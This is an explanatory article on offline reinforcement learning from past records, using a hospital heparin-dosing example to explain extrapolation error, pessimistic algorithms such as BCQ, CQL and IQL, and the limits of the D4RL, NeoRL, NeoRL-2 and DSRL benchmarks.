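# Offline reinforcement learning for high-stakes decisions: from benchmark results to real use

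## Learning decisions from past records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. An algorithm learns which actions lead to the highest total of a numerical reward over time. It usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead learns a decision rule entirely from a fixed set of past records, such as treatment histories or the logs of an industrial plant, and the rule is used only after learning has finished.

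Hospitals and industrial plants hold many such records and have good reason not to experiment. *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker and Levine, 2020) describes trial-and-error data collection in fields like health care as costly, slow or "even irresponsible". Learning from records avoids that risk during the learning stage. Using the learned rule is still a problem, because a rule that improves on past practice must differ from it somewhere, and the records usually contain few examples of those different decisions. Researchers have developed most of their methods on simulated benchmark tasks, where they can test any candidate rule by running it, but a hospital has to choose a rule without that test.

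### A dosing problem in formal terms

A hospital ward might give a patient heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, by continuous infusion. Every six hours a nurse measures how long the patient's blood takes to clot, and a clinician sets the infusion rate for the next six hours. Too little heparin leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding.

The *state* $s$ is the information available at the moment of decision, here the clotting time, the patient's weight and the current rate. The *action* $a$ is the new rate. The *reward* $r$ scores what follows, for example 1 if the next clotting time is in the target range, 0 if it is not, and a large negative number for a major bleed. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy the clinicians followed while the records accumulated, even if nobody wrote it down, is the *behaviour policy*,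 $\pi_b$. The policy the algorithm produces is the *learned policy*.

Adding a rule for how the next state depends on the present state and action gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant about the past. Hospital records may not meet that assumption. For example, if a clinician lowered the rate because of bruising that nobody entered in the record, the recorded state is incomplete. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the state can always include the patient's whole history. However, the state may then become too large to work with.

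A policy's goal is a high expected *discounted return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three checks with rewards 1, 0 and 1 are worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Discounting works like a soft time limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions, which here is ten, or two and a half days.

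The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It matters because the next reward alone can mislead: a high infusion rate may bring the clotting time into range at the next check and push it far past the range at the one after. If the ward knew the Q-function of the best possible policy, it could simply choose, in each state, the rate with the highest Q. The classic method for estimating that function is Q-learning. It goes through the recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state $s'$, and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

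$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The target combines a recorded reward with the algorithm's current estimate of what the next state is worth. Building one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

### Online and offline learning when mistakes do harm

Online RL alternates between acting and updating the policy. Many online algorithms also reuse old data, but they keep adding new data collected with the latest policy. In offline RL, the dataset does not change during training.

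In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that set much of the field's vocabulary, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wrote that clinicians would find it difficult to treat a patient with a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one would be out of the question. Researchers therefore can't freely try policies on patients, either to train them or to compare finished candidates.

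Severe harms are often rare, so a set of records may contain none. Suppose a certain heparin rate causes a major bleed in one patient in 200. If the records contain ten patients on that rate, there is a 95% chance that none of them bled. With a hundred patients, the chance is still about 61%. When no bleed is recorded, the average recorded reward makes the rate look safer than it is, and no algorithm can learn from a bleed that isn't in the data.

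A learned policy must also improve on existing care. In a simulated game, scoring well above random play is progress. On the ward, clinicians already keep many patients in range, so a policy that matches them adds little and one that falls short does harm. To do better, a policy must depart from what the clinicians did. This is why Levine and colleagues describe offline RL as answering counterfactual queries, in which the algorithm must estimate what would have happened under actions other than the recorded ones.

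### How maximisation turns noise into a decision

Suppose the records for one kind of patient contain two doses, and each reward is 1 for in range or 0 for out of range. Clinicians gave dose A 990 times, with a mean reward of 0.60, and dose B ten times, with a mean reward of 0.80. The true mean reward of dose B is 0.50, but nobody on the ward knows this. Plain maximisation picks B because its recorded mean is higher.

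A treatment that works half the time will, by chance, succeed in at least eight of ten patients about 5% of the time. If the records held ten such rarely used doses, each truly worth 0.50, the chance that at least one showed 0.80 or better would be above 40%, and a rule that picks the highest estimate would select it. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general argument that even if every estimate is right on average, the expected value of the largest estimate is at least as high as the true maximum (by Jensen's inequality). Poorly recorded actions, whose estimates vary more, can inflate this expected value further.

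A neural network estimates values even for actions that have no records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that result when the data lack a combination of state and action. They traced the error to three causes. There may be no data near the action. A few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the full range of outcomes. Training also gives most weight to common records, so the fit can be poor for the actions the new policy chooses. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded actions with the actions that maximised the learned Q-function on D4RL, a collection of mostly simulated robot tasks. The maximising actions were almost always at the limit of what the task allowed, while the recorded actions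 were well inside it. On a hospital ward, a similar error could set a pump to its highest setting because the estimated value was still rising where the data ended.

Repeated updates then spread the error. Let the patient return to the same kind of state at every check, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

1. On the first pass, the algorithm estimates the state's best value as 0.80, from dose B.
2. On the second, the target for dose B is 0.80 plus 0.9 × 0.80, which makes 1.52.
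3. On the third it is 0.80 plus 0.9 × 1.52, or about 2.17, and further passes bring it close to 8.

The true value of always giving dose A is 6, compared with 5.99 for the clinicians' own mixture and 5 for always giving dose B. The estimate for the new policy is therefore a third above the value of current practice, while the policy's true value is a sixth below it. The error also spreads to earlier states. Even a state with thousands of accurate records of what happened next gets a wrong value if it leads to the state where dose B looks good.

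Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into an inequality. Write $\zeta_k$ for the total error of the Q-function after update $k$, and $\delta_k$ for the new error that the update itself introduces. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Each update carries over the worst error at the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, and adds a new one. If each new error is at most $\delta$, the bound on the total error grows towards $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that "maximization selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then propagates it".

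Fujimoto and colleagues showed this effect by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, in a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot. One agent collected the data by acting, while the other only learned from it and did much worse in every trial. In another test, the offline agent trained on a million steps by an expert but soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and failed. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent's real returns were negative even though its estimated values were large and positive, and a bigger dataset did not fix this.

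The same optimism is often useful in online learning, because an agent that overrates an action tries it, gets a poor reward and corrects the estimate. An agent trained offline cannot test its estimate this way until the policy is in use.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations and actions in the records and those that arise when the learned policy is used. It has two sources, which require different remedies.

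The first comes from the policy's own choices. During training, the algorithm estimates the values of actions that clinicians rarely or never took, which introduces extrapolation error. In use, the different actions also lead to different states. A policy that gives more heparin than the clinicians did will lead to more very long clotting times, which are rare in the records. Small mistakes can then compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that copies recorded decisions, all generously assumed to be optimal. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the records, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ decisions grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could gather correct labels in the states it actually reaches, the bound would grow with $H\epsilon$. Over five days of heparin, with 20 decisions and a 1% error rate,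 the two terms are 4 and 0.2.

The second kind occurs when conditions change. For example, the hospital next door may have older patients, the laboratory may replace its clotting test, or a new guideline may alter which patients get heparin. Gazi and colleagues treat such changes as a challenge separate from the shortage of trials. They observe that in digital health, technology and society change within a few years, which alters the relation between actions and rewards and sometimes the variables themselves. Even a large earlier dataset may match the next group of patients poorly.

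Keeping a policy close to the recorded decisions reduces the shift between its choices and those in the records, but it does not protect against a change in the patient population. Even an exact copy of the old clinicians' habits can fail in a ward where those habits no longer suit the patients. An analyst can detect the first kind of shift by comparing the learned policy's choices with the records, but detecting the second requires data from the new setting.

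### Pessimism, and a setting that picks the treatment

Pessimism is the common remedy for the shift that the policy itself causes. It means lowering the estimated value of actions that the records support poorly, or keeping the policy near the recorded actions. The simplest version subtracts from each estimate a multiple of its standard error, which measures how far a mean may be from the true value by chance. The standard errors for the two heparin doses are about 0.016 and 0.126.

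| Standard errors subtracted | Dose A | Dose B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | B |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | A |

The chosen dose changes at a multiplier of about 1.8. The multiplier is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that somebody fixes before the algorithm runs. Setting it to 2 is better in this case only because the true value of dose B is 0.50. If that value were 0.75, the same records and setting would have kept patients on the worse dose. With a simulator, the analyst could run both policies and keep the better one. On the ward, the records do not directly show which policy is better, so even a cautious method depends on someone's judgement in choosing the multiplier.

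### Four basic algorithms

**Behaviour cloning** uses no rewards at all. It fits a policy to the recorded decisions by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right],$$

where $D$ is the dataset. On the two-dose records it gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, as the clinicians did. It makes a natural baseline, because a more elaborate method that cannot beat it has gained nothing from the rewards.

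**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)**, from Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps the Q-learning target but restricts the maximum to actions resembling those in the records. For a choice among a few doses, the version in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) is the relevant one. It first estimates the behaviour policy, then uses

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\delta(s')} Q(s',a'), \qquad \mathcal{A}_\delta(s') = \left\{a' : \frac{\pi_b(a'|s')}{\max_{\hat a}\pi_b(\hat a|s')} > \delta\right\}.$$

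The threshold $\delta$ controls how cautious the method is. At 0 the method is plain Q-learning, and as $\delta$ approaches 1 it imitates the most common action. Dose B is about 1% as common as dose A, so any threshold above roughly 0.01 rules it out. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) searched over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in simulated sepsis treatment, and all three would rule out B regardless of its results. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an idealised form of the method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires that an action in a given state always has the same outcome, which is not true of patients.

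**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every action available and changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The first term in the bracket is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions look best. The second term raises the values of recorded actions back up. An action that looks good and has many records keeps roughly the same value, while one that looks good on few records ends up with a lower value. The weight $\alpha$ controls how cautious the estimates are. With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its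 true value. In the two-dose case, the exact solution ranks dose B below dose A once $\alpha$ passes about 0.004.

BCQ's threshold and CQL's penalty depend on an action's *share* of the records, whereas the standard error depends on the *count*. If every count on the ward were 100 times larger, dose B would have a thousand records and a standard error of about 0.013. If its mean were still 0.80, the case for using it would be strong. But its share would still be 1%, so an unchanged $\delta$ or $\alpha$ would discourage its use as much as before. In the theory for CQL, the $\alpha$ needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but the user has to make the adjustment.

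**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum with a second function, $V(s)$, which estimates what a good recorded action in that state is worth. They fit it with a lopsided squared error:

$$\min_V \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

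At $\tau = 0.5$ this is an ordinary average over the clinicians' actions. As $\tau$ rises towards 1, actions with $Q(s,a)$ above $V(s)$ count for more, and $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The Q-function then learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Finally, behaviour cloning extracts the policy, weighting each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$ so that better actions count for more.

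The main control on caution is $\tau$. The second is $\beta$, and a small $\beta$ keeps the policy close to plain cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues used $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$ for simulated maze tasks, and $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$ for simulated walking and running. Dose B shows a limit of the approach. IQL does not exclude B, because B is in the records, and B's lucky average counts in its favour. The extracted policy gives B to about 2% of patients when $\beta = 3$, about 7% when $\beta = 10$, and more than half when $\beta$ is above roughly 23.

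### Why many records are not enough

All four methods depend on *coverage*, meaning how well the records contain the situations and actions that the learned policy would produce. A common formal measure, concentrability, compares how often a policy would visit each combination of state and action with how often that combination occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio. For a policy that always gives dose B, the ratio in the example is 100. Collecting twice as many records from the same clinicians leaves it at 100. If they had never given B, the ratio would be infinite, and a million more records of dose A would provide no evidence of what B does. Coverage is worse for sequences of decisions. If clinicians chose B independently 1% of the time, only one in 10,000 pairs of consecutive decisions would be B both times. Importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's performance by reweighting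 old histories, is also less reliable when such sequences are scarce.

Levine and colleagues assumed adequate coverage because an algorithm that cannot run trials cannot improve it. Later researchers studied how much an algorithm gains from coverage, and their results were discouraging.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) made two generous assumptions. A weighted sum of $d$ known features could represent the Q-function of every policy exactly, and the records varied as evenly as possible across those features. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression needs only a moderate amount of data for a single decision. But they proved that for some problems with a horizon of $H$ decisions, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records just to estimate the value of one given policy. With ten features, that is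 nearly ten million records for ten decisions and about 95 trillion for twenty. Because the result concerns evaluation, it also applies to methods such as fitted Q-evaluation, which judge a finished policy by fitting its Q-function. Wang and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this requirement, which are to use records close to what the policy itself would do or to make much stronger assumptions about what the model can represent.

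Even variation across features is a weak notion of coverage, because it can leave important states unrecorded. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes bounded concentrability, which means that the data cover everything any policy could reach. This stronger assumption is still not enough. In the paper's hard cases, the required number of records grows with the number of possible states, which is enormous for a patient described by a dozen measurements. These cases are hard because the data include states that no policy can reach, or can reach only at other times, and these records create misleading correlations with the states that matter. When the data come from actual policies, the number of records needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially in the concentrability ratio or the effective horizon.

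These worst-case theorems show that hard problems exist, but learning from a particular ward's heparin records may be much easier. Earlier analyses obtained good guarantees by also assuming completeness, which requires the chosen family of functions to contain the result of every Q-learning update. Completeness is much harder to check than coverage. A hospital can count how often its clinicians gave each dose to each kind of patient, but no similar count would show whether a neural network can represent the result of every update.

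## What the benchmark suites measure: D4RL, NeoRL and NeoRL-2

A benchmark suite for offline RL pairs fixed datasets with simulators. Researchers train a policy on a dataset, then run it in the simulator and add up the reward it earns. Everyone uses the same datasets and simulators, so the results are comparable. The usual choice is D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning). *Minari* (2026), which describes a newer library of such datasets, calls D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark".

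### Tasks and data in D4RL

Before 2020, researchers mostly tested offline methods on data left over from training online agents. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) considered this data a poor stand-in for the records of working systems, where people or hand-written controllers make the decisions, often for some other goal. They assembled seven groups of simulated tasks, with about a million recorded steps in a typical dataset.

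| Group | What the policy controls | Where the records come from |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | A ball that must reach a goal in a maze | A route planner heading for random goals |
| AntMaze | A four-legged robot in the same mazes, with a reward only at the goal | The same planner, directing a trained walking policy |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Simple robots that hop, walk or run | Random, partly trained and expert policies, and mixtures |
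| Adroit | A robot hand using a hammer, door, pen or ball | 25 human demonstrations per task, and trained policies |
| FrankaKitchen | A robot arm in a kitchen | Human demonstrations |
| Flow | Automated cars in traffic | A mathematical model of human driving, and random driving |
| CARLA | A car, from camera images | Hand-written driving rules |

Some of these datasets contain no complete example of the task. In a maze, one record may run from A to B and another from B to C, while the test requires a route from A to C. Fu and colleagues call joining such records *stitching*. On one medium-sized maze for the four-legged robot, behaviour cloning scored 0 out of 100 and CQL scored 61.2, so using the rewards helped. Every method did poorly on some other tasks, such as simulated town driving, where the best score was 1.9.

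RL Unplugged, a suite that Gülçehre and colleagues released in the same year, covers Atari video games and simulated robots. Its data come from the training runs of online agents, which Fu and colleagues saw as its main shortcoming.

### The normalised score

Raw rewards in a maze and in a traffic simulation have different units, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

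On the normalised scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. For example, Fu and colleagues trained CQL on data from a partly trained policy for the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. The learned policy earned 5,232 per run, compared with 12,135 for the expert and about −280 for random actions. It beat random actions by 5,512, and the expert beat them by 12,415, so the learned policy's score is 100 × 5,512 / 12,415, or 44.4. Behaviour cloning earned 4,196 on the same data, for a score of 36.1.

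The suite defines "expert" differently across tasks. For the half-cheetah it is an agent that trained online, for Maze2D and Flow it is the hand-written controller that collected the data, and for AntMaze it is an estimate of the highest possible score. An average over all the tasks therefore mixes different scales. A policy can score above 100, as CQL did with 157.2 on one traffic task.

The formula also has no term for the behaviour policy, which is a more serious limitation for practical use. Suppose random dosing of heparin kept 20% of patients in range, ideal dosing 80%, and the ward's clinicians 65%. The clinicians would score 75. A learned policy with a score of 60 would look respectable in a results table, but it would keep only 56% of patients in range, fewer than the clinicians already do.

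Comparisons across years also need some care. The original D4RL software is no longer maintained. *Minari* regenerated the tasks with current simulators, and the new data are not identical to the old.

### What the usual protocol takes for granted

In ordinary use, a D4RL dataset gives the reward for every step, and the simulator scores the finished policy by the same rule. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in an early version of *NeoRL*, a rival benchmark, that real historical data contain no rewards. Somebody has to compute them from a stated goal, and may choose the goal badly.

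They also have a simulator that reproduces the test conditions exactly. Many use it to choose hyperparameters as well as to measure the final result, and the ranking of methods can depend on how much each one is tuned this way. Fu and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another, for example tuning on the half-cheetah and reporting on the hopper, a one-legged robot. Qin and colleagues objected that this still assumes a simulator that resembles the real system. Anyone who had one could gain more by training the policy in it.

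Finally, the data are often unusually informative. D4RL's "medium-replay" datasets record everything an online agent did while it learned, including its early mistakes. Such records, which a hospital ward does not have, let an offline method learn what happens after many kinds of bad action.

### NeoRL: cautious data and a test before deployment

Qin, Zhang and colleagues had applied RL to recommendation, sales promotion and industrial control before they built NeoRL. The published version of *NeoRL* (2022) lists three gaps between that work and the existing benchmarks: the benchmarks' data were too exploratory, their baseline was too weak, and they didn't require anyone to validate a policy before running it.

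To record more cautious behaviour, NeoRL trained an online agent on each task and collected data with saved policies that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert's performance. In most tasks, these policies took their preferred action 80% of the time and a slightly varied one otherwise. In the most random environments, they always took their preferred action. The datasets contain 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs. The smallest size is realistic for some systems. For example, a power grid whose records are split by week produces about 52 runs a year. The suite has 52 tasks in seven domains, including an industrial control simulator, stock trading, energy storage in buildings and a sales platform.

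The baseline was weak because the data were noisy. When researchers add random variation to a policy while it collects records, the average reward in those records falls below what the policy would earn without it. A method can then beat the records, or a policy cloned from them, and still be worse than the system already in use. NeoRL therefore compares each method with the noise-free version of the behaviour policy, which Qin and colleagues call the working policy.

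For validation, Qin and colleagues set aside records from a separate policy of similar quality. They used these records to choose among the trained candidates with two OPE methods, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and weighted importance sampling, which gives less variable estimates than ordinary importance sampling. They also chose candidates by their performance in the simulator, as an upper limit on what each method could achieve. The table gives average ranks among ten entries, where 1 is best. CRR is a form of cloning that gives more weight to actions with high estimated value.

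| Entry | Simulator chooses | FQE chooses | Importance sampling chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Working policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| BCQ | 6.08 | 6.10 | 5.85 |

When policies were selected by running them in the simulator, CQL was the only method that clearly beat cloning or the working policy. Two average ranks had to differ by about 1.88 to count as statistically distinct. Together, the six offline RL methods tested, including CQL, failed to beat cloning in 152 of 312 comparisons. When policies were selected using only recorded data, CQL lost its lead, and cloning and the working policy had the best average ranks. CQL could produce good policies, but neither OPE method could reliably identify them, and both sometimes gave high estimates to policies that did very badly in the simulator.

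Qin and colleagues also compared gains over the behaviour policy on similar robot tasks in D4RL and NeoRL. The gain was larger on D4RL in 10 of 12 comparisons. BCQ, for example, gained 22.5 points on D4RL's hopper and 5.7 on NeoRL's. On the walking robot, it gained 42.3 points in D4RL and 18.7 in NeoRL. The datasets differed in more than the amount of exploration, so exploration may not explain the whole drop.

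Going from 100 to 1,000 runs of the same cautious kind raised the average score of five of the seven learning methods, but only three improved again with 10,000. This fits the earlier point that more records from the same clinicians do not improve coverage.

### NeoRL-2: delays, disturbances and limits

After more industrial projects, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), from the same company and university, decided that cautious data were only part of the difficulty. In *NeoRL-2*, they built seven tasks around problems they had met in practice, each with its own simulator. They designed the simulators to reproduce those problems, not to be highly realistic.

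The NeoRL-2 data are conservative because the policies that collected them added no random variation. In one task, two blocks joined by springs and dampers must come to rest at target positions. The data come from a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, which Gao and colleagues deliberately left at a middling setting. Some datasets are also small. The one for nuclear fusion, where real experiments are expensive, has 20 runs with 2,000 steps in total.

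In the pipeline and glucose tasks, actions have delayed effects. The pipeline controller adjusts a gate at the start of a 100-metre pipe to reach a target flow at the far end. The water takes 25 steps to arrive, so the reward at any moment reflects a decision made 25 steps earlier. The recorded state includes the last 25 flows and actions because the current flow alone is not enough to predict what comes next. In the glucose task, a policy sets insulin for a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours, and both meals and insulin affect blood glucose gradually.

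**Outside disturbances.** Wind pushes a landing rocket, and ground friction changes from run to run for a hopping robot. The policy can observe these conditions but cannot influence them. Real systems have similar disturbances, such as weather that affects a data centre's cooling.

**Global safety constraints.** A running robot must go as fast as it can without exceeding a speed of about 3.21, and it loses 100 points if it does. The robot never exceeds the limit in the recorded data, so there is no example of the penalty. Reward rises with speed up to the limit, and a method that simply extends this trend would make the robot go too fast.

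Gao and colleagues tested nine methods, including behaviour cloning and, again, CQL. TD3BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to a standard online algorithm. EDAC trains many Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate. RAMBO and MOBILE first learn a model of the system from the records, then train a policy partly inside that model. Scores use the same 0-to-100 scale as D4RL.

| Task | Score of the data | Methods above the data, out of 9 | Best method | Difference from the data |
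|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 3 | TD3BC | +12.7 |
| Glucose control | 73.9 | 2 | Behaviour cloning | +1.2 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 2 | TD3BC | +4.5 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 28.7 | 8 | MOBILE | +6.4 |
| Blocks and springs | 56.6 | 9 | EDAC | +22.0 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 7 | RAMBO | +10.9 |
| Runner with speed limit | 73.6 | 0 | CQL | −2.4 |

Across all the tasks, 31 of the 63 results beat the data's score, but many of the gains were small. TD3BC beat the data on six tasks, more than any other method, but gained at least five points on only two. No method gained that much on more than three tasks, and none reached 95, the score at which Gao and colleagues would call a task solved.

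Even these results are somewhat generous. Gao and colleagues chose hyperparameters by testing in the simulator, because they did not consider any OPE method stable enough. They also ran each setting with only three random seeds. TD3BC's gain on the pipeline is less than twice its standard error of 7.5. Part of the improvement also came without using rewards, since behavior cloning alone gained 8.5 points on the blocks and 6.5 on fusion.

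The glucose task is the closest to medicine, and most methods did very badly on it. Behaviour cloning and TD3BC roughly matched the data, scoring about 74 to 75, while every other method scored below 35. CQL scored 11, so its pessimism did not prevent a large loss, even with settings chosen using the simulator. A hospital that had chosen CQL for its reputation on D4RL, and had no simulator to check it in, would have had no warning from the benchmark scores. These results cover methods available in early 2025, and later ones may do better.

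### High scores from wrong rewards

A good score ought to mean that a method has used the rewards well. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training policies on data whose rewards had been replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then scored the policies with the true reward.

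The table shows their results for ATAC on the hopper task, where the goal is to move forward quickly without falling. ATAC is a pessimistic algorithm that trains a policy against a Q-function chosen to be unfavourable to that policy.

| Rewards in the data | One partly trained policy ("medium") | Full training history ("medium-replay") |
|---|---|---|
| True | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| All zero | 94.0 | 65.7 |
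| Random | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| Sign reversed | 91.5 | 48.1 |
| *Score of the data* | *44.3* | *15.0* |

On the medium data, all three kinds of wrong reward produced better policies than the true reward did, and those policies scored more than twice as high as the data. An agent learning online from the reversed rewards would lose fewer points by falling over at once, since it loses more with every further step.

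Li and colleagues trace the result to two causes that work together. One is pessimism, which assigns low values to leaving the recorded situations and so trains the policy to stay in them for as long as possible. They call this a survival instinct. In their settings, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and all rewards zero, staying in the recorded situations forever is worth 0, while ATAC could value leaving them as low as −200. With reversed rewards, let $R$ be the largest loss in any single step. Staying forever then loses at most $R/(1-\gamma) = 100R$, while ATAC could value leaving as low as $-200R$, so staying can still look better.

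The other cause is a bias in the data. A run ends when the hopper falls, so longer runs tend to score higher, and in the medium data the score is almost proportional to the run's length. When Li and colleagues prepared the data with wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the hopper fell, so the data no longer included falls. A policy that stays within this data has to keep the hopper upright, and an upright hopper in the data is usually moving forward. Trained with zero rewards, ATAC kept the hopper up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, compared with 457 in an average recorded run.

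Their results for other data support this explanation. The medium-replay data come from many policies, so a method can stay close to the data and still perform well or badly, and the true reward made a large difference. In the half-cheetah data, every run lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information. CQL scored 57.2 on these data with the true rewards and about 43 with each of the wrong ones, which is roughly what imitation scores. The effect also depends on the method. With reversed rewards, CQL did slightly better than with true ones on the hopper's medium data, but its score on the walking robot's medium data fell from 81.4 to 14.5.

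The experiment has two weak points. Deleting the falls might have helped the policies trained with wrong rewards, but when Li and colleagues also deleted them from the data with true rewards, ATAC scored 88.1, still below 94.0. The tuning is harder to dismiss, because they used the true score in the simulator to choose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and kind of reward, from up to four combinations of settings. The true reward therefore influenced which policy they reported, even though it was absent from training. Someone with the wrong reward and no simulator could not have made that choice.

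A high score on D4RL may therefore reflect skill at using rewards, or it may reflect caution applied to data in which cautious behaviour happens to be good. Li and colleagues suggest a control experiment: train on wrong rewards too, and see how much of the score remains. They turn it into a measure of the bias in a dataset,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}})},$$

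where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the others are the true returns of the three policies with wrong rewards. If 100 is the best normalised score, the table gives about 12 for the medium data and 1.9 for the medium-replay data. A policy's own score should carry less weight as evidence of reward learning when this number is large.

Medical records may not have the helpful bias of the hopper data. A short stay in intensive care can mean that the patient recovered or died, so a longer record is not a sign of good care. Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

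### Cost limits in DSRL

In D4RL, a dangerous action matters only if it lowers the reward. Constrained offline RL treats danger separately. Each step has a reward and also a *cost*, for example 1 if a car leaves its lane and 0 otherwise. Writing $R$ for the total reward of a run and $C$ for its total cost, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \kappa,$$

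where $\kappa$ is the cost limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the DSRL suite for this problem in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks in robot navigation, robot movement and simulated driving, with more than 75,000 recorded runs. To make the data, they trained policies under many cost limits and thinned out runs with similar reward and cost. The data cover a wide range of safe and unsafe behaviour, with every violation labelled. Filters can make a dataset harder, for instance by removing runs that combine high reward with low cost, or by relabelling some dangerous runs as if they had gone well.

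Unlike the records for NeoRL-2's speed-limit task, DSRL's data contain violations, so a method can learn what one looks like. It could not learn this from the records of a plant that has always shut down before reaching a dangerous temperature.

Li and colleagues describe the usual scoring method, which divides a policy's total cost by the limit, repeats this for limits of 20, 40 and 80, and averages the three results. A policy counts as safe if the average is at most 1. For example, a policy with a mean cost of 30 under all three limits has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by half.

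A more basic weakness is that the constraint applies to the average cost over runs. A policy with a cost of 10 in every run has a mean cost of 10, and so does one with no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Both satisfy a limit of 20 and get the same cost score. By Markov's inequality, a mean cost of at most 20 guarantees only that no more than 2% of runs reach a cost of 1,000, which for a drug pump could mean a disaster in one patient in fifty.

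A rare violation may also be missing from the test, like the rare bleeds on the heparin ward. A one-in-200 event has a 78% chance of not occurring in 50 runs. A hospital would need a separate limit on the probability of a severe event, and enough test runs to check it. Adding up costs can also make many small violations count the same as one fatal mistake.

Li and colleagues tried ordinary pessimistic methods on 16 of the DSRL tasks after deleting every step with a cost. A policy that stays close to the remaining data should then be safe. One of these methods, ATAC, met the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task met it on seven. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

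### The case for simulated tests

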